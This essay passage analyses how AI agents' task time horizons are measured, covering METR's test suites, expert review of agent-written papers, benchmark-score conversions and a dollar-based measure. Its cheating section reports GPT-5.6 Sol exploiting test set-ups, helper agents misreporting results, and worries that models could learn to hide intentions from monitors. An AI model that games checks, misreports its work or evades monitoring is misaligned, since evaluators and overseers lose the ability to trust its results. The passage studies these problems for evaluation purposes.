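At an acceptance rate of 50%, which is about what METR found on SWE-bench after its adjustment, the agent has no 50% horizon at all, because even perfect test results would lead to acceptance only half the time. (METR still got eight minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it fitted a new curve to the maintainers' decisions, and a logistic curve always crosses 50% somewhere.)

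Stricter scoring would also increase human completion times, because people would have to write the documentation that a maintainer expects, which someone racing to pass a set of tests leaves out. If this makes every task take people 50% longer, the 2.5-hour horizon in the table becomes about 3.7 hours, which offsets only a small part of the drop.

If reviewers accept a smaller share of results as tasks lengthen, the time horizon based on their judgments will also grow more slowly than the published one. METR's data can't show whether this happens. Scores under maintainer review rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference is barely significant and shrinks when METR includes only the models that led the field when they were released.

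### Expert review of research

Some long tasks have no tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research question of an unpublished paper and had its authors grade each agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The answer couldn't have leaked, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other is about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and a separate budget for experiments.

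Two agent-written papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and the original authors thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, and built papers around narrow negative findings. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared.

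The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the main criticisms had little to do with taste. One author objected that after trying a few signals without success, the agent concluded that no useful signal existed. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

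The result is weaker evidence about time horizons than it may seem, because two failures are not surprising on tasks this long. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and *b* of 0.6 would fail both of two independent week-long tasks about 48% of the time, and both of two month-long tasks about 77% of the time. A pass-or-fail test would not have produced the descriptions of how the agents failed, which are more informative than the two rejections.

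The experiment also tested model judges on open-ended work. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds, but it was too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether these AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

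Anonymous peer review would remove the graders' bias, but it is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

Expert review is also the most expensive method. Suppose a suite has ten month-long tasks with six runs each, and an expert paid $150 an hour needs 20 hours to grade each result, the low end of the grading time on PaperBench. Reviewing one model would take 1,200 hours and cost $180,000, compared with about $4,000 for a model judge at $66 per result. Reviewing seven models would cost as much as timing people on all ten tasks. Even so, METR's staff scored some open-ended tasks themselves in November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

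### Cheating

Agents can also cheat on automatically scored tasks. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting the test set-up and using a strategy that the task forbids, and it normally marks such runs as failures. This rule made little difference while cheating was rare, but in June 2026 it largely determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard scaffold. It then calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

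| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the highest figure is nearly seven work weeks. That is at least 24 times the lowest figure, a gap of about 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress.

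A few long tasks are enough to produce a spread like this. In the earlier simplified example, five 20-hour tasks determine the horizon of an agent with *b* of 0.6. If the agent solves two honestly, cheats on two and fails one, its horizon is 12.5 hours when cheating counts as failure (two of five passed) and 99 hours when it counts as success (four of five). Excluding the two disputed tasks leaves two passes out of three and a horizon of about 45 hours, based on even less data.

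METR calculated three figures, each treating the runs with cheating differently, and considered none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes the agent couldn't do the task, although it may have taken a shortcut on something it could have solved. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do, and gives a figure far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR doesn't trust the suite. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR caught, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

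The standard method is still the most useful of the three, because someone who needs the work done gains nothing from a faked result. Its result is best read as the horizon for work the agent delivers under those instructions, which may be shorter than the horizon for work the agent could do.

METR concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review didn't change any conclusions. Because METR's estimate relies partly on the trend, it isn't an independent check of the trend, and the evaluation adds little evidence on whether progress is speeding up.

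### Why longer runs are harder to review

For each evaluation, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide the final scores. Each step takes more work as runs get longer.

If the agent works at the same pace, a 19-day run produces a record about 33 times as long as a 14-hour run does. A language model can read all of it, but a person who understands the project has to confirm its findings. On a two-hour task, a reviewer can usually see whether the agent followed the instructions. In a month-long project, agents legitimately simplify problems, reuse existing code and drop features that turn out not to matter, and the reviewer has to distinguish these decisions from cheating.

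Longer runs also give an agent more chances to cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 0.5% chance of cheating in each hour it runs. It would cheat at least once in about 7% of 14-hour runs and 90% of 19-day runs. If any cheating makes the whole run a failure, at most about 10% of the 19-day runs can pass, however good the rest of the work is. If reviewers instead excuse cheating that didn't affect the result, they have to trace its effects through everything the agent did afterwards.

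Checking also depends on how openly a model reasons. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning that found many cases of cheating, and warns that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train the model to make its reasoning look better, because such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. METR added that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

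Cheating may be less of a problem when people score the work instead of a program. Kirgis and colleagues searched the records of their research agents and found no significant cheating. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one run on their research question, reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. The evidence is only a handful of runs on two questions, and the agents knew that people would judge the papers. But expert graders are probably harder to exploit than a test program, and that would be a reason to pay for some expert review even on tasks that a program could score.

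## METR's second suite: a trial of the method on longer work

In November 2026, METR tried longer tasks and human graders in the same update. Kinniment and colleagues reported the results in a post on what public models can do that might speed up AI research and development. Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined that speed-up at Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence.

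In the update, time horizons across TH1.1 and TH2 together kept doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks whose success a program can check. Models were weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America, which relays MIT Technology Review's story on the post. The post covers public models, so its trend lags behind what developers have in house. A developer that keeps a model for three or four months before releasing it is about one doubling ahead of the trend.

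### How long the new tasks had to be

Cotra counted 19 software tasks in TH1.1 that should take people longer than eight hours. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March she wrote that her colleagues at METR might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure agents through the end of the year. She guessed that agents would have a horizon of more than 100 hours on such tasks by then.

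The trend gives a slightly lower figure. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon at the launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and doubles it every 110 days. The last column assumes that a suite needs tasks about twice as long as the horizon it measures, which was the ratio at TH1.1's limit.

| Date | Best 50% horizon on trend | Longest tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2026 (TH2 published) | 67 hours | 134 hours |
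| End of December 2026 | 87 hours | 173 hours |
| End of March 2027 | 153 hours | 305 hours |
| End of June 2027 | 271 hours | 542 hours |

TH2 therefore needed several tasks longer than three work weeks to measure the best models at its release. By the end of 2026 it needed tasks longer than one work month, and by mid-2027 it would need tasks longer than three work months. The human times for TH2's longer tasks are estimates, so any measurement in this range depends on how accurate they are.

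### Joining two suites into one trend

A doubling time calculated across two suites is accurate only if both use the same scale. Suppose the best horizon really doubled 3.3 times in a year, or once every 3.6 months, and METR measured the model at the start of the year on TH1.1 and the one at the end on TH2. If TH2's human times were twice as long as they should be, the chart would show 4.3 doublings, or one every 2.8 months. If they were half as long as they should be, it would show 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.1 months.

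A trend fitted to many models over several years is less sensitive to the change of suite, because most of its points come from the older suite. But the change does affect the recent pace, which forecasters care about most.

Running the same models on TH1.1 and TH2 catches some of the error. METR made a similar comparison when it measured Claude Opus 4.5 on both TH1 and TH1.1, so it could see how much the change of suite altered the result. Comparing TH1.1 with TH2 works only where both give trustworthy horizons, which for TH1.1 means up to about 16 hours. Agreement in that range shows that TH2's shorter tasks are on the right scale, but it is little evidence about tasks of several weeks, because TH1.1 has none that long.

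In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. The November post has an appendix of time horizon diagnostics. The kind of plot Nguyen and Fithian propose shows each task's difficulty for agents, inferred from their passes and failures, against the time the task takes humans. If the long tasks fall on the same straight line as the shorter ones, the scale still works.

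Such a plot is harder to interpret when the human times are estimates. If month-long tasks turn out easier for agents than the line predicts, the relationship between human time and difficulty may have changed, or the experts may have guessed a month for work that takes two weeks. The plot would look the same in both cases, and only timing people on some of the long tasks could show which explanation is right.

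### How quickly success falls

Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents do somewhat worse on costlier tasks. Longer work generally costs more, so some decline is what METR's curve predicts. The size of the decline matters because it determines how precisely anyone can locate the 50% point. Near that point,

error in the horizon, in doublings = error in the log-odds of success / *b*

An error of five percentage points in the success rate, such as measuring 55% instead of 50%, changes the log-odds by 0.2. If *b* is 0.6, that error shifts the horizon by a third of a doubling, or about 26%. If *b* is 0.2, it shifts the horizon by a full doubling. A gentle decline in success means that agents cope well with long tasks, but it also lets a few lucky or unlucky runs double or halve the measured horizon.

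Data from inside a company give a rough idea of the slope on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The log-odds therefore fall by about 0.46 over one doubling of task length. In March, when the rates were 23% and 13%, they fell by about 0.69. Both values are near the 0.6 used so far, but two groups of tasks can't show what happens at 40 or 160 hours. If the slope is becoming gentler, measuring horizons precisely will take more tasks at each length, which is expensive when the tasks are long.

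### Tasks that need judgment

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires judging each attempt quickly and reliably. A program can check within seconds whether code passes its tests, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Developers can therefore train models most effectively on the kind of task in METR's older suites.

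In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam credits METR with understanding that checkable tasks leave out the mess of real work and with trying to close the gap. Training and testing probably reinforce each other. If developers train agents on checkable tasks and evaluators test them on the same kind of task, time horizons can grow quickly without much change in how well agents decide what is worth doing.

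METR included two judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

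These statements are hard to reconcile if the bar is usefulness. The most likely explanation seems to be that a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to run. If so, the best models went from clearly inadequate to roughly adequate in a year, but had not yet saved METR's researchers any work. The lack of useful designs is the more important result for judging whether AI can automate research, while the change over the year matters more for forecasts.

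Getting no useful designs from a model is more discouraging after more attempts. A model that produced a useful design one time in ten would still produce none in ten attempts about 35% of the time, but none in 50 attempts less than 1% of the time. The result is less discouraging if the same reviewers would also reject many designs by people. In METR's SWE-bench study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human solutions that their own projects had accepted. Useful ideas for new evaluations are probably rarer than acceptable bug fixes, so a skilled person's designs might often fail too.

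METR's staff are unusually well qualified to grade this task because they design evaluations for a living. They may also have fixed ideas about what a good evaluation looks like, just as the authors who graded the AI-written NeurIPS papers may have had fixed ideas about their own research questions.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI researchers also have to tell good arguments from bad ones before they have any experimental results, for instance when deciding which of two explanations to test. Reading and scoring an argument probably takes a person minutes or hours, whereas by November 2026 agents could do software tasks that take people days. If so, the time people need is a poor guide to which kind of task is harder for models.

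### Why the judgment results can't become a horizon

The descriptions "clearly below" and "borderline above" show the direction of change but not its speed. To calculate a doubling time, METR would need to know how long the tasks take humans and have a fixed standard for passing them.

The pass mark matters most for models whose designs are close to it. Suppose the quality of a model's designs is normally distributed with its average at the pass mark, so that half of them pass. If reviewers raise the mark by half a standard deviation, only 31% pass. With *b* at 0.6, this would cut the model's time horizon by a factor of 2.5, or nearly five months of progress at the recent pace. Reviewers could easily change their standards that much within a year without noticing, especially if they see many designs and grow tired of the common ones.

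Combining open-ended judgment tasks with checkable ones in a single fit would also make the horizon depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 64 hours on checkable tasks and four hours on open-ended ones, with *b* at 0.6 for both. If half the tasks at every length are open-ended, its overall success rate falls to 50% at 16 hours. But the agent passes 77% of the checkable 16-hour tasks and 23% of the open-ended ones, so the combined horizon describes neither kind of work. If only a quarter of the tasks are open-ended, the combined horizon is about 36 hours. An evaluator could more than double the horizon by changing the mix, and if a suite became more open-ended over time, its combined horizon would understate progress.

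Even among programming tasks, the horizon depends heavily on how precisely the task is specified. Cotra pointed out in March that agents had written a web browser and a compiler, and had moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person working alone many weeks or months. She concluded that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite, whose tasks are less precisely specified, was about 12 hours. The gap is at least three doublings, or 11 months at the recent pace. TH2's results are therefore comparable with TH1.1's only if the long tasks are about as precisely specified as the short ones.

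Matt Putz, one of the post's authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the NeurIPS experiment, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and his own experiment had found a similar pattern. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

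MIT Technology Review also reported disagreement about why OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Judgment may be only part of the reason. Employees' requests can be vague or impossible, and the people who would otherwise do the work already know the code, so they take less time than METR's newcomers. METR's judgment tasks are useful because they test one possible cause of the gap directly, whereas a company's overall success rate combines the effects of all of them.

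### Whether a month-long task is still one task

Cotra raises a more basic doubt about horizons of several weeks. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour job such as fixing a failing test, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. An eight-hour job such as writing a simple browser game has parts, but they affect each other so much that one person working through the day is probably fastest. In a month-long software project such as building an online shop, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system, and both may benefit from a written plan. Projects that take years of labour are almost always divided among a team.

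She therefore suspects that many long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If this were completely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. If the recent trend continues, the best 50% horizon will pass 80 hours in December 2026. But doing tasks consistently requires a success rate above 50%, and with *b* at 0.6, the 80% horizon would not reach 80 hours until about the end of August 2027.

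Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might itself be a two-month task. The six-month project would then be only about as hard as a two-month one, which is 1.6 doublings easier, and agents would succeed at it nearly six months sooner. Agents are also cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate.

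One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. The table shows how this would change the scale for a team of ten if a larger share of the work could be split up on longer projects. The shares are illustrative, and the calculation ignores coordination time.

| One person's time | Share that must happen in sequence | Time for a team of ten |
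|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 80% | 6.6 hours |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 60% | 26 hours |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 40% | 77 hours |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 10% | 380 hours |

Going from a work week to a work year takes 5.6 doublings of one person's time but only 3.9 doublings of team time. If difficulty for agents follows team time, and their ability keeps rising at the pace that now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months, they would progress from week-long to year-long projects in about 14 months instead of 20. Someone extrapolating METR's chart would then predict too late a date for agents completing year-long projects. But team time would be even harder to measure than individual time, because METR would have to hire ten people at once to time a single attempt.

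METR's rule against divisible work also limits what TH2 can contain, because few long projects qualify. Cotra's tentative example of a task that really takes a year is a mathematician working on a hard conjecture until a breakthrough comes, but nobody knows how long a human would take to settle an unsolved conjecture. If METR relaxed the rule, a month-long time horizon might mean only that an agent can do a series of one-week tasks.

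TH2 can probably give useful measurements of horizons up to a work week or two on checkable software tasks, if it has enough tasks of around a month and METR has timed people on some of them. Measuring a work-month horizon would require tasks so long that their human times would be harder to check and more of them could be split into shorter tasks. If the recent trend continues, agents will reach that horizon around April 2027, only five months after METR published the suite.

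## Proxies from other tests: capability indices and spending

METR has no usable time horizon for many recent models. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured, and it has no reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. All of these models have scores on other tests, which forecasters use to estimate the missing horizons. Those tests don't record how long a person needs, so the estimates depend on relating their scores to human time.

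### One scale from many benchmarks

The usual starting point is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI built it because models tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years. The index links old and new benchmarks using models tested on both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

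score = σ( α × (*C* − *D*) )

Here *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues inferred each benchmark's difficulty from the scores rather than from how long the tasks take people. They fitted all the unknowns together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

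Epoch AI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. A score of 162.5 means little by itself, which is one reason people want to convert it into hours.

### Converting points into hours

The conversion uses models that have both an ECI score and a measured time horizon. A forecaster plots the logarithm of the horizon against the score, fits a straight line, and uses it to estimate the horizon of a model that has only a score.

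The slope of that line is the number of points per doubling. Suppose the best score rises by 15 points a year and the best horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year. Each doubling then corresponds to 15 / 3 = 5 points, and Epoch AI reported about the same ratio when it launched the index. If a model with 150 points has a four-hour horizon, a model with 160 points would have a horizon two doublings longer, or 16 hours. Both rates in the example are rounded, and small changes in them noticeably change the ratio. With 14 points a year and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is 4.2 points per doubling.

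Ho and colleagues fitted the line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest. For those remaining models, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. If their horizons were spread evenly between GPT-4's four minutes and GPT-5's roughly three hours, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.5, or roughly two months of progress.

The index predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data to be tested, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means that guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better. This is surprising, because its coding problems look more like METR's tasks than the problems in most of the other benchmarks do.

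### The exchange rate changes

A straight line assumes that a doubling takes the same number of points at every level. The horizons that Lee reads from METR's chart, combined with Epoch AI's scores, allow a rough check:

| Model | ECI | 50% horizon | Points per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | 142.7 | 40 minutes | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3 hours | 3.4 |
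| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 12 hours | 2.5 |

The last figure depends on a very uncertain measurement. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 was closer to eight hours, as seems likely, the final step took 3.5 points per doubling, about the same as the step before. Even then, recent doublings have taken fewer points than the five-point rule assumes.

The step from GPT-4 to o1 is also odd. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for agents, so doublings in that range should have taken few index points, but each took more than in any other step in the table. This may be because o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, improved much more on the mathematics and science questions in the index than on METR's software tasks. Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. If each doubling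 always took the same number of points, both would have sped up by the same factor at the same time.

Individual models can also be far from the line. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, with scores of 156.2 and 155.0. By the five-point rule, the OpenAI model should have a horizon about 19% longer. But METR's first estimates were 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 (recorded before the March correction in Akimov 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*). Some of that gap is probably measurement error, but Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models do better on coding than their overall capability predicts.

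The effects of these choices accumulate when someone converts a score beyond those of the measured models into a time horizon. The table gives the horizon calculated for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5 points, using two starting models and three exchange rates.

| Starting model | 5 points per doubling | 4.2 points | 3.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150 points, 3 hours) | 17 hours | 24 hours | 38 hours |
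| Claude Opus 4.6 (155 points, 12 hours) | 34 hours | 41 hours | 55 hours |

A proper fit to all the measured models at once would probably land inside this range, but the ends are 1.7 doublings apart, which is about six months of progress. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score itself is 6.4 points wide. At five points per doubling, that uncertainty alone spans a factor of 2.4 in the estimate.

The same arithmetic, starting from Opus 4.6 with the five-point rule, gives about 28 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Measured in doublings, that is almost exactly halfway between the 11 hours METR got when it counted cheating as failure and the 71 hours it got when it excluded runs with cheating, so the conversion doesn't show which treatment was better.

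### Published conversions

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the index to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, according to the news site Aigazine. The fit had an R² of 0.92. METR's estimates on TH1.1 were about twice the predictions, at 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but both predictions are still too low by a factor of at least 1.5.

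Other conversions use AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, which adds the company's own benchmarks. Anthropic publishes the scores only as a plot, so a statistical consultant who has worked for both METR and Epoch read the values off the image for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The fitted line matched the measured 50% horizons with an R² above 0.99. The consultant did the same in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* after Anthropic published new scores.

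| Model | 50% horizon, first version | 50% horizon, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not yet released | 20.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours |

The two models that appear in both versions lost 16% to 18%, although the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic had calculated the new scores from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which seems to have shifted the whole plot. The nearly perfect R² did not reveal this problem. A high R² is also easy to get when two quantities both rise steadily with each release, and it measures the fit only for the models used to draw the line.

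The first conversion predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR measured 3.1 hours. But the consultant points out that METR tested the weaker early version, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the conversion. TH1.1 couldn't test the 50% prediction of 40 hours either, because none of its tasks are that long.

Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also used AECI to estimate that the best available models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours. Todd's and the consultant's estimates start from the same Anthropic scores, so their agreement adds little evidence.

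Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the index much further, to October 2028, when they expected a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). They appear to mean calendar weeks of 168 hours, because their formula gives about 1,900 hours for the capability they forecast, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 work weeks. Seventeen calendar weeks contain as many hours as 17 work months. The longest horizon in their data was a few hours, so the forecast extends the conversion about ten doublings beyond the data.

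### Ceilings behind the index

Every benchmark in the index has a maximum score, though the index itself does not. Ho and colleagues treated FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, as one of the hardest benchmarks, far beyond the models of late 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one still unsolved by any AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

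A benchmark score near the maximum gives little information about how strong a model is. Under the index's formula, going from 41 to 42 correct answers out of 43 requires almost eight times as large a gain in capability as going from 21 to 22. A model that solves all 43 could be slightly or vastly stronger than Astra.

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 of the problems and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. Faulty tests can hold a strong model well below 100%, so the index rates it too low, while memorised answers raise its score.

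New benchmarks can replace the ones that models have solved, but few models do well on a very new benchmark, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates its difficulty for that reason. Epoch also refits the index whenever it adds data, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Anyone converting scores into hours has to refit the line each time.

Better benchmarks would not correct errors in METR's measurements. Any systematic error in the human times, such as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler tested, carries over to every converted horizon. The conversion also assumes that each doubling of task length adds as much difficulty beyond 30 hours as it does below. If it adds twice as much, a model with a converted horizon of 120 hours has a true horizon of only 60. The benchmarks in the index can't test this assumption, because it concerns how difficulty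 grows in long tasks.

### Measuring in money instead of time

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that needs neither a suite of timed tasks nor a pass mark. It applies to optimisation problems, where the goal is to improve a number, such as a program's speed, as much as possible. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which spending on the agent or on a person yields the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent yields more improvement than the person, and above it, less.

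If a person needs *h* dollars for each 1% improvement, and *g*(*x*) is the percentage improvement an agent has found after spending *x* dollars, the expenditure horizon is the budget where

*g*(*x*) = *x* / *h*

Suppose *h* is $2,500, and an agent finds a 0.8% improvement with its first $500, reaches 1.2% at $3,000 and then finds nothing more. A person would get 0.2% for $500 and 1.2% for $3,000. The person matches the agent at $3,000, so that is the expenditure horizon.

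METR uses a comparison with picking apples to explain why repeating the $500 attempt adds little. An agent can reach only the low branches, and by a second run, most of those apples are already picked. A person works more slowly but can reach higher. The comparison also implies that an agent will look worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, over 82 successive records. METR (2026) had argued in April that contests like this are suited to comparing people with agents, because the history of records gives a rough idea of how much human effort the progress took.

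To estimate that cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code changes and discussions. On the six records covered by the interviews, the model's estimates were 37% too low in total. For one of them, its estimate was about seven hours, while the contributor reported 40, mostly spent reading and experimenting. After correcting for the underestimate, METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

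METR then gave six AI models one long run each, starting from record 78, set in March 2026. Each agent could use 32 chips for its experiments and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including chip costs. METR re-ran the solutions more than 40 times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that keeps its best result will favor lucky runs.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0 because their apparent gains disappeared in the re-runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speed-up of about 1%. A typical human record is worth about as much as one of these runs.

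The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5's faster data loading but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings. If only the speed-up from acceptable ideas counts, a person could have matched Opus 4.8's run for about $2,250 and GPT-5.5's for about $1,250.

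Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that money. The waste doesn't change the horizon if the agent's progress has already levelled off. For an agent that levels off at about 1.3%, the human line crosses that level at about $3,300, whether the agent spent $500 or $3,000 to get there.

### How much the human cost matters

The estimate of human cost has a much larger effect. METR recalculated the horizons for a cheaper and a more expensive person:

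| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120 and reverses the order of the two models at the low end. METR expected the improvement at the crossing point to be steadier than the dollar figure, and it is between the last two rows, going from 1.32% to 1.44% for Opus 4.8. At a human cost of $1,000, the improvement is only 0.12%, because a person that cheap overtakes the agent almost immediately. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit on a run, so it appears to assume that the agent would have found no further improvement with more money.

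The true human cost of a 1% speed-up is probably higher than $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending over the year on thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, more than the 24-hour average for the six records covered in the interviews. If everyone's effort doubled, a 1% speed-up would cost nearly $5,000 and the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be about $7,000. The $2,500 also leaves out the work of researchers whose published ideas contributors borrowed.

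METR suggests converting a dollar horizon to time by dividing it by the wage, though it calls this awkward when much of the money is spent on experiments. At $150 an hour, $3,300 converts to 22 hours, close to the 20 hours that the AECI conversion gave for the same model. The match is probably a coincidence, since the table's other rows give 0.8 and 96 hours.

### What the measure gains and loses

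A continuous score gives more information from each expensive run than a pass/fail score. If METR had set a pass mark of a 2% speed-up, all six models would have failed, and the test could not have distinguished GPT-5 from Opus 4.8. Putting everything in dollars also makes the agent's budget explicit, which a time horizon doesn't.

Agents look much cheaper elsewhere partly because the speedrun's costs include experiments. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. That estimate concerns the cost of running the model on tasks with a defined end point. In the speedrun, most of the money went on chips, and agents could always keep trying to cut another fraction of a second.

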